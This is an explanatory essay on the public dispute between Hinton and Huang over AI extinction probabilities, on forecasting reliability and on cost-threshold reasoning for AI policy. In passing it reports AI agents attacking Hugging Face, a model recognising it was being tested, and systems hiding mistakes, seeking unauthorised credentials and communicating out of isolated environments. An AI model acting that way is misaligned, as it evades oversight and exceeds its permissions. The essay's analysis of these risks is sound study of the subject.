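Klein asked about yet another outcome. Scribner describes the estimate as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, and Dina describes it as the chance of "societal destruction". Hinton has usually given his range for extinction or an AI takeover, but people could survive a societal collapse.

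Huang is right that no measurement or model produced Hinton's number, which is still a guess despite his Nobel Prize. But researchers have studied the question, and some of their results would have supported Huang's case. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, far below Hinton's range. Neither Scribner nor Dina reports Huang citing such a study.

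Other research is less helpful to him. In October 2026, a commission of 35 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked the threats to human health up to 2100. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese commentary, the commission ranked malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict highest but stressed that such disasters were still unlikely. That ranking is also expert judgement, and it concerns people misusing AI more than AI taking over.

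Huang's argument about how AI works is better than his complaint about the number. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*, he told Klein that AI is software with an objective and no will of its own, so safety is an engineering problem. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face exposed two such problems. The testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had told the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verifying chips and 20 percent into designing them. Huang thinks most AI laboratories do the reverse, and he expects that to change.

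One weakness in the comparison with chips is that one of Anthropic's models sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which a chip can't do and which makes verification harder. An AI system also doesn't need a will in order to do damage, since Hinton's sub-goal argument requires only an objective and the ability to plan.

### Where does zero come from?

Huang has given a figure too, putting the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0 percent, according to NDTV Profit. Geo News (2026) quotes him as saying there is "virtually no chance" of extinction by then. In July he had told an interviewer that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

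None of these reports gives a method for Huang's 0 percent. If lacking a method disqualifies Hinton's 10 percent, it also disqualifies Huang's figure. Geo News reports that Hinton made this point to CNN, arguing that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before.

Zero by 2030, as a rounded figure, is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. Even if progress is rapid, its median expert gave only a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and extinction would be less likely.

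An exact zero is a much stronger claim. Under Bayes' rule, a person updates a belief by multiplying its odds by a factor that reflects the new evidence. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 and then sees evidence a hundred times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one should move to about 1 percent, but a belief that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, because any number times zero is zero. Huang doesn't seem to mean an exact zero, since he can imagine evidence that would change his mind. He told Klein that if the laboratories say they can't contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down".

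Huang's figure also covers a much shorter period than Hinton's usual one. A person could believe that AI will be too weak to end humanity before 2030 and still put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 15 percent. DoNews omits the date and reports Huang as saying that the chance of AI destroying humanity is zero, so his forecast for the next four years appears to have no time limit.

If people are still here in 2031, that won't settle the dispute. Suppose an observer is equally inclined to believe Huang's zero and a rival estimate of 4 percent by the end of 2030, which is roughly what a steady 10 percent per decade implies. Survival is certain on Huang's view and 96 percent likely on the other, so after it happens the observer should put the probability that Huang was right at

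0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96) = 0.51

It was 50 percent before.

### Hinton's answers

Hinton had conceded Huang's main point six weeks before Huang made it. His descriptions of the figure in 2026 run as follows.

| Month and setting | How Hinton described the figure |
|---|---|
| August, CNN | A "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence for precise probabilities |
| September, Newsnight | "Not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knows how to make one |
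| September, NDTV | More a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate |
| October, The Guardian | Not a prediction, but a way of conveying that something extremely serious could really happen |
| October, press talk in Vienna | A sign of a serious possibility, and also that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing |

That autumn the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Der Standard* also carried a joking figure of 11.73 percent, which has no statistical basis. The joke is that nobody could know the probability to two decimal places.

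Hinton had attached caveats like these to his figures for years, so the replies are not a retreat. He also didn't lower the range in response to Huang. In the Guardian interview, as DoNews reports it, he repeated 10 to 20 percent for extinction in the next few decades and said his position hadn't changed.

Hinton's remark that he was not predicting anything is informative because he had earlier endorsed a figure as a credence. In Geneva in 2025, Nicholas Thompson asked him whether the odds of the tiger eating its owner, Hinton's image for AI destroying people, were 20 percent in 20 years. "That seems like a good bet to me, yes," Hinton replied, in Digital Watch's transcript. Calling odds a good bet expresses a belief about how likely the outcome is, whereas someone who offers a number only to convey seriousness could just as well choose 5 or 30 percent.

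The two remarks are compatible if Hinton used "predicting" to mean saying that a catastrophe will happen, because a 10 to 20 percent chance means it probably won't. But if he meant that the number was only a signal, it makes little sense to use it in a calculation or cite it to a parliament as an estimate.

News' *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that in Vienna Hinton divided people into deniers at zero, prophets of doom at 99 percent, and reasonable people like himself who see a significant probability. This is a fair description of his position, but being between two extremes isn't evidence for a particular number, since someone at 2 percent or 60 percent is between them too.

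He said people will probably be fine "if we do the right thing." It is unclear whether his 10 to 20 percent assumes that they will. Like Amodei, he ties the outcome to people's choices, but he gave no separate figures for good and bad choices.

None of these accounts reports Hinton mentioning the higher private estimate he gave at METR in 2024. That would have been a more informative qualification than "gut feeling", because listeners would have learned that his gut feeling was higher than the figure he stated.

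### When a number means "I don't know"

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, psychologists who study how people judge risk, have shown that a percentage can express ignorance. In a 1999 paper, *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, they examined why people asked for a probability so often answer exactly 50. Many seem to be translating the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech can mean "I have no idea". People gave such answers more often when the question was open than when they marked a scale from 0 to 100.

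This can badly distort an average. In the late 1990s, American teenagers in a large survey put their chance of dying within the next year at nearly 20 percent on average, although the true rate was below 0.1 percent. Many of them answered 50, though few can have believed they had an even chance of dying that year.

Hinton's 50 percent in The Spectator in May 2023 was an answer of this kind, and he explained it as one. His 10 to 20 percent is harder to interpret. He rules out both 1 percent and near-certainty, so he doesn't mean that he has no idea. But he seems to use the figure partly as a substitute for words, roughly "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore".

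Surveys of AI researchers may contain both sorts of answer. If a third of respondents wrote 50 to mean "I don't know" and everyone else wrote 2, the mean would be 18 percent, though nobody held that view. This can't fully explain the mean of 18.3 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, because the median was 10 percent rather than 2. Still, the possibility is a good reason to look at the individual answers as well as the mean.

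Even a sincere probability doesn't show how firmly the person holds it. A gambler might give heads a 50 percent chance on two different coins, one that has come up heads in half of several thousand tosses and one that is visibly bent and has never been tossed. If both then land heads three times in a row, the gambler should stay at about 50 percent for the first coin. For the bent one, a gambler who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now say 80 percent, or (3 + 1)/(3 + 2).

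A "wild guess", like the estimate for the bent coin, should move easily with new evidence, but Hinton's range has hardly moved since June 2024. He told NDTV that AI agents had "just reached that point" where they are powerful enough to break into other accounts and set up their own means of communication. DoNews also reports that he thinks AI is improving itself faster than anyone imagined and that this raises the chance of human extinction, yet the article gives the same 10 to 20 percent. He may have found reasons for hope that offset the bad news, or the range may have become a fixed phrase that he no longer revises.

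An interviewer can find out what a speaker means by a number by asking a follow-up question. Later surveys have asked people who answer 50 percent whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are unsure. Hinton's interviewers could ask what he would have to see next year to change his figure to 5 percent or to 40 percent.

### The radiologists who kept their jobs

Huang's evidence for the poor track record is a forecast Hinton made at a Toronto conference in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

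The ten years ended in 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that AI is now used in nearly every area of radiology, but radiologists are still in short supply. Huang explains this by distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose. In radiology, reading scans is a task and diagnosing disease is the purpose. He told Klein that AI had increased demand for radiologists, because hospitals that process cases faster earn more.

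Hinton told Thompson in Geneva that he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", adding that he didn't mean exactly three. He said this was partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical professions are. Tripling five years would move the deadline to about 2031. The Decoder reports a different admission, that he had put too much weight on image analysis. If the forecast was only early, radiologists should still worry. But if he misunderstood the job, and it is mostly something other than reading scans, a better scan reader may never replace them.

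The radiology case supports Huang's complaint about harm, since it shows that a confident, well-meant warning can do damage. Radiologists take years to train, so a country that followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have had a worse shortage in the 2020s.

The radiology case is weaker as evidence about extinction. Hinton called his radiology forecast obvious, and it was wrong, but he calls his extinction figure a guess. That figure leaves an 80 to 90 percent chance that extinction doesn't happen, so humanity's survival so far doesn't count against it much.

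The failed prediction is more telling as an example of how Hinton reasons. He knew much more about image recognition than about hospitals, and he gave most weight to what he knew. He might be repeating that mistake with superintelligence, by thinking hard about how capable the machines will be and too little about the laws, habits and institutions that could slow or stop them. Hinton could reply that hospitals were able to refuse a tool they didn't trust, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait for anyone to adopt them. That reply holds for systems that escape control, but most AI will reach the world through people who decide to use it.

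Readers could correct for Hinton's error instead of ignoring him. If he tends to expect things three times too soon, his 10 to 20 percent over 30 years becomes 10 to 20 percent over 90 years, or about 3.5 to 7 percent over the first 30 at a steady rate. But his mistakes don't all run in the same direction. He now expects superintelligence much sooner than he once did, so he believes his earlier estimate on this central question was too late.

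### Fame and foresight

Musk's dated forecasts about AI have mostly been too early. In April 2019 he told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none in service. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2025, with four months of that period left, he told Ted Cruz that AI would be smarter than the smartest human in ten years. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, credits Musk with real technical insight but says he also gives "absurd numbers and timelines".

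Huang has misjudged AI in the other direction, with a forecast about his own industry that was too cautious. In the April 2026 interview that thezvi discusses, he took responsibility for letting Anthropic build its systems mainly on other companies' chips. He hadn't understood how much computing power Anthropic would need, and had assumed it could get by on ordinary venture capital. In the interview where he said "enough predictions", he also predicted that the world might need a billion times more computation than before, and that demand for chips wouldn't fall in the next two or three years.

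The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts like these can predict events. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that many of them barely beat chance and did worse than simple extrapolations of current trends. The experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate on average than their lesser-known colleagues. People who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

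Tetlock's result is a reason not to treat fame as a sign of accuracy, whether the famous person is Hinton, Musk or Huang. It also counts against confident denials, because events that his experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 percent of the time.

The finding only partly applies to AI catastrophe, which has never happened. Tetlock could score his experts by comparing their forecasts with events such as elections and the fall of governments, and even then their accuracy fell towards chance when they looked about five years ahead. Hinton is looking ten to thirty years ahead. There's little reason to trust his figure as a measurement, but Tetlock's research doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

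Hinton has since made a forecast that is easier to check than most of his statements about extinction, because it names an event and a deadline. In an interview with The Guardian in November 2026, he compared the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and said an event on the scale of Chernobyl could follow that year or the next. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) gives his examples, an AI attack that causes severe power cuts or paralyses the financial system for a week. But he said only that such an event could happen and gave no probability, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if none occurred by the end of 2027.

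### Who gains from which number?

Hinton and Huang have each questioned the other side's motives. Hinton told NDTV that people who see no danger, like Huang, "have a large financial interest in not slowing down" AI, because Huang wants to sell more chips. He thought Huang faced little political opposition in the United States because President Trump listens to Huang and many companies are afraid of alienating Trump. In the Guardian interview, he said that nobody can assess the risk scientifically, so everyone goes by gut feeling, which tends to match their financial interests.

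Huang asks the same question about people who warn governments. Earlier in 2026, on the podcast *No Priors*, he asked what purpose their "end-of-the-world scenarios" served and whether they wanted regulations that would "suffocate startups". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'* reports that when the host asked if he meant that established companies were using regulation against competitors, he said he didn't know. He also admitted that the people he was criticising say "a lot of very sensible things". Scribner adds that Huang has suggested some of the talk is meant to generate business for the cybersecurity industry.

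All of them have something to gain. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Anthropic and xAI need investors, and a company that says its technology could end the world is also saying that it's powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this "doom trolling" and made the case on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* in June 2026. Jacob Coxon denied in his resignation post that the warnings were marketing. His denial carries some weight because he was leaving Anthropic and urging people to act against the company's plans.

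Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. He has no AI company to promote, which removes one source of bias but doesn't show whether his 10 percent figure is right. He does have a public role warning about AI, and he gave his November interview before the premiere of a documentary about him and Demis Hassabis. He told The Guardian that he felt obliged to sacrifice his professional reputation completely to draw attention to the danger.

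Hinton's rule about gut feelings fits Huang well but not Amodei or Musk, who run AI companies and have given figures about as high as Hinton's. Their figures would fit the rule if fear helps sell AI, but then a company head's wish to sell AI could explain either a high or a low figure, and it couldn't help anyone decide which is closer to the truth.

A claim usually deserves less weight as evidence when the speaker has a stake in it, but the stake doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. Suppose Huang, who sells chips, would deny the danger 95 percent of the time if it were small and 90 percent of the time if it were large. A listener who starts with a 10 percent chance that the danger is large (odds of 1 to 9) should lower it only to about 9.5 percent (odds of 0.90 to 8.55) after hearing his denial. Raising it to 20 percent because he called the danger nonsense would be a mistake, since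 people with a stake often say true things.

Statements that go against the speaker's own interests are more informative. Huang told Klein that laboratories, which are among his customers, should shut down if they can't contain their experiments. He supported a call by more than 1,300 laboratory employees for outside safety auditors, but rejected the employees' claim that competition stops companies from slowing down on their own. He also expects laboratories to use ten times as much computing power for evaluation, which would benefit Nvidia, so even this advice isn't disinterested. thezvi, who accuses Huang of "self-serving" arguments, owns Nvidia shares.

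In November, Hinton went further and said, according to Portfolio, that Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk know exactly how great the risks are but care only about money. Outsiders can't check what the head of a company privately believes, though anyone can look up what the company sells. They also can't check what the people who warn governments really intend, which Huang has questioned.

Outsiders could check Huang's claim that containment is ordinary engineering. An auditor can put capable agents in a sandbox, give them a reason to escape, and record how often they succeed. Hinton and Amodei also want independent evaluators to test the models. Such a test wouldn't give a probability of extinction, but its result wouldn't depend on Huang's commercial interests or Hinton's reasons for leaving Google.

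## Can an unsupported percentage justify a policy?

In the September 2026 interview where he called his 10 to 20 percent estimate a gut feeling, Hinton also argued that AI development should slow down, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. A month later he explained to The Guardian how a guess could be a reason to act. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that people who hear that a bus has a 10 percent chance of crashing won't get on it, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk."

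Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody would board a bus that had a 10 percent chance of crashing.
2. The chance that AI ends in catastrophe may be about as high.
3. The catastrophe would be worse than a crash, because if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance".
4. So people should take strong precautions before going any further.

Hinton doesn't think the exact number matters much. In DoNews' version of the interview, he adds that we don't know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious. But most people would board a bus with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, so the argument needs a figure that is roughly right.

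### How AI differs from a bus

Percentages for AI catastrophe aren't based on a count of past cases, as a passenger would assume of a claim that one bus in ten crashes. The lack of a count matters less than it seems, because people also act on informed guesses. If a mechanic looked under a bus and guessed that it had a one in ten chance of crashing, most people would wait for the next one without asking for statistics.

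They would wait because they lose so little by waiting. Suppose instead that a wildfire is approaching the town, and anyone who stays has a 30 percent chance of dying. People should then board the bus even if it has a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash. AI is less urgent than escaping a fire, but if Amodei is right that powerful AI would bring rapid cures, some patients would die during a delay.

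AI also differs from the bus in that a passenger can avoid the crash by refusing to board, but nobody can avoid the risk from a superintelligence that someone else builds. Most of the people at risk from AI never agreed to that risk, so the moral case for precautions is stronger than it is for the bus. The practical case is weaker if other countries carry on developing AI, as Lord Markham feared.

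A nervous bus passenger can reasonably ask the driver to wait while someone checks the brakes. Much of what Hinton asks for, such as independent testing, is closer to that inspection than to giving up travel. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* also quotes him calling for "a lot of money" for research into AIs that "will always like us more than they like themselves". The bus comparison is a good argument for measures like these, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban.

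### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has adequate grounds for any particular probability of extinction from AI, so governments shouldn't base policy on one. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using forecasts privately. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because other people can decline the bet. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, especially when the restriction harms some people much more than others. They give the example of restricting openly released AI models, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from those models.

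Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic. One is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these helps much in estimating how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

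A forecaster can also work from a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to collapse agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step calculation looks a little like the astronomers' method, but he had to supply every probability himself.

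Failing that, a forecaster can point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. They add that a track record can't expose someone who exaggerates very rare dangers. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1 percent, that one would call a one-in-a-million risk 1 percent. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two would differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the squared-gap score.

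This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a risk is 1 percent and not one in a million, but it applies less to Hinton's range. Under the logarithmic score, detecting an exaggeration takes roughly 1/*f*⁴ forecasts, where *f* is the lowest figure the forecaster will give. For someone who never goes below 10 percent, that is about ten thousand. Few people make that many forecasts, but an exaggeration that large could in principle be detected. Hinton's figure is hard to check mainly because there are no similar events to test him on.

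Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gave zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to guess low, but leave those aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high figures and so have to defend them. That choice puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Hinton thinks AI companies should have to show that their products are safe, and someone who agrees with him would want to look just as closely at the reasons estimates might be too low.

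### Can a guess still be useful?

Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for events that happen only once in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. In his example, Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a president a 17 percent chance of impeachment. An oil trader who plans around that number will do better in the long run than one who plans around a random number. The trader can use the 17 percent exactly as if it were a probability, even though critics may say it isn't really one.

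Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander. They accept in principle that people can give probabilities for unique events, and object only that these particular probabilities lack evidence. So the host of the podcast Doom Debates was too quick to accuse them of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning in the episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). The Samotsvety example even supports their argument, because the trader has reason to trust the 17 percent only if the team has done well on similar questions, and nobody has such a record on extinction.

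Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. The word "unlikely" could describe either a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of reaching Mars by 2050, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

According to the forum summary of *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, numbers also let others track who forecasts AI progress accurately, and people can use them alongside tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they think forecasts of AI milestones can help policymakers.

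A better objection came from Aryeh Englander, who commented on the essay and asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. They promised to defend that claim in a later essay, but it concerns a probability they say nobody can estimate. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought such policies should also do good if the risk is high. Without that second requirement, a government would in effect be assuming that the risk is low.

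### When does a precaution pay?

A government can sometimes decide without knowing the probability, as long as it knows which side of a threshold the probability is on. Suppose a measure would remove one tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Let *P* be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, *L* the value of everything that would be lost, and *c* the cost of the measure as a share of *L*. The measure prevents an expected loss of 0.1*PL* and costs *cL*, so it pays if

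0.1*PL* > *cL*, or *P* > 10*c*

The threshold is 0.5 percent if *c* is 0.05 percent, and 15 percent if *c* is 1.5 percent. The table gives the net gain from each measure as a share of *L*.

| Probability of catastrophe | Cheap measure (*c* = 0.05%) | Expensive measure (*c* = 1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.04% | −1.49% |
| 1% | +0.05% | −1.40% |
| 5% | +0.45% | −1.00% |
| 10% | +0.95% | −0.50% |
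| 20% | +1.95% | +0.50% |
| 25% | +2.45% | +1.00% |

Any estimate of 1 percent or more is high enough to support the cheap measure. That includes the figures given by Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent falls just short. The threshold for the expensive measure is 15 percent, the midpoint of Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent, so his figure doesn't help decide whether to adopt it.

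Suppose *L* is a hundred years of the world's economic output. The cheap measure would then cost about 18 days of output and the expensive one a year and a half. Even 18 days of output is far more than any government spends on testing AI models, so many real proposals would have a much lower threshold if they actually removed a tenth of the risk.

The one-tenth reduction is uncertain. If a measure instead removes a share *r* of the risk, the threshold becomes *c*/*r*. When *r* is only 1 percent, the cheap measure needs a probability above 5 percent. The expensive one would need a probability above 150 percent, which is impossible, so it can't be justified. And if a measure makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do, it isn't worth having at any probability. Legislators who quote a p(doom) rarely say what *r* would be.

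A second commenter on their essay explained why *r* is hard to estimate. With an asteroid, analysts can work out the risk if nobody does anything, then ask how much a plan to divert it would help. With AI, it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

The value of *L* can also settle the question almost regardless of the probability. For someone who counts a million years of future output instead of a hundred, the expensive measure is worth its cost at any risk above 0.0015 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. With *L* that large, Hinton and a superforecaster would reach the same conclusion, and the disagreement would be about how much weight to give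 people who don't exist yet.

### Buying time and information

Rough figures can also justify further study. Suppose a government is considering the expensive measure and thinks a thorough investigation is equally likely to put the risk at 5 or 25 percent. The average is 15 percent, so adopting the measure now has an expected net gain of zero. If the government investigates first, it can adopt the measure only when the answer is 25 percent, for a net gain of 1 percent of *L*. That answer has a 50 percent chance, so the investigation is worth 0.5 percent of *L*, ten times the cost of the cheap measure.

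This works only if the investigation can tell the two cases apart before it is too late to act. Months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds, which isn't encouraging. Experiments on how AI systems behave are more promising than further debate, because their results can surprise both sides.

Rough figures are a weaker basis for measures that are hard to undo than for those that are easy to reverse. A government that spends too much on safety research can cut the budget next year. If it bans superintelligence and a hostile state builds it instead, it may have no way to recover. Hinton would answer that building superintelligence is the least reversible step. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports his view that even a relatively small chance of extinction deserves serious attention for this reason. Both points favour whichever course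 is easier to reverse. A temporary pause is usually reversible if rivals join it, but not if a rival can use the time to build an unsafe system first.

### Doing without a single figure

Hinton sometimes argues for caution without relying on a number. On Newsnight, before he accepted 10 percent, he said that people don't know what will happen and "should obviously be cautious", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). In a November interview with The Guardian, he returned to his comparison with drug regulation. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that before companies release a model, they should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that it does more good than harm. He pointed to thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as proof that suing the maker after a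 product is released isn't enough.

This moves the burden of proof to the companies, but it doesn't avoid the problem of probability. A drug company can give its product to thousands of volunteers and count the side effects, but nobody can run a similar trial for human extinction. If the authority required statistical evidence about extinction, no advanced model could pass, and the rule would amount to a ban. If it considered only measurable harms, a model might pass without being tested for the danger Hinton fears most. Officials would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. They would also have to choose which dangers deserve this treatment, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, governments don't worry much about alien invasion.

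Another approach is to link precautions to what AI systems can do in tests. For example, a law could require a company to stop work on a model if its agents escape from a sandbox in more than a set share of trials. Hinton and Huang could both support such a rule despite their very different figures, because Huang has said laboratories that can't contain their experiments should shut down. Regulators could look for kinds of behaviour that have already been reported. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected behaviour in September 2026, including systems that hid their mistakes, sought credentials they weren't authorised to have and communicated through environments that were supposed to be isolated.

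The hard part is finding a test that measures what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question on whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. A sandbox test could also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. The people who set the limit would also need to estimate how much danger a failed test indicates, though they could revise that estimate as results came in.

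Some forecasters give a wide range instead of one number. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but preferred to show the whole range of possibilities because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The mean is still the right number for the break-even calculation if the decision can't wait. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 60 percent. Their mean is 6.9 percent, but if they reported only the most likely value, 1 percent, a measure that breaks even at 5 percent would wrongly look like a waste of money.

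A range better shows whether a decision depends on the uncertainty. With a range of 1 to 30 percent, the cheap measure is worth its cost at both ends, while the expensive one is worth it only in the upper half or so. A commenter on the forum post *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* recommends robust decision making, which looks for choices that do reasonably well under many different assumptions. The commenter also points out that a bill that halves a risk does so whatever the size of the risk. So if two measures cost the same and one removes twice as much of the risk, it is the better choice whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. The probability matters only for deciding whether either measure is worth its cost.

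### What people hear when nobody gives a number

If a scientist who distrusts all these figures refuses to give one, people may take the silence to mean that the risk is close to zero. Similarly, if civil servants assessing a safety law list its costs in pounds but leave the value of preventing a catastrophe blank, their total is the same as if that value were zero.

Experts could use words instead of percentages, but Astral Codex Ten warns that banning numbers would push them into saying things like "a little likely, but not super likely". Numbers can be just as confusing. Lina Khan, the trade regulator, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, which is the middle of the range Hinton gives as a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor say her figure is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimist. They conclude that experts are turning vague fears into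 precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather experts spoke as bluntly as the 2023 statement on extinction, which contains no percentage, although they strongly disagree with it.

Khan's remark supports explaining a number more than withholding it. If she had named one precaution she thought a 15 percent risk justified and one she thought it didn't, listeners would have understood much better what she meant by optimism.
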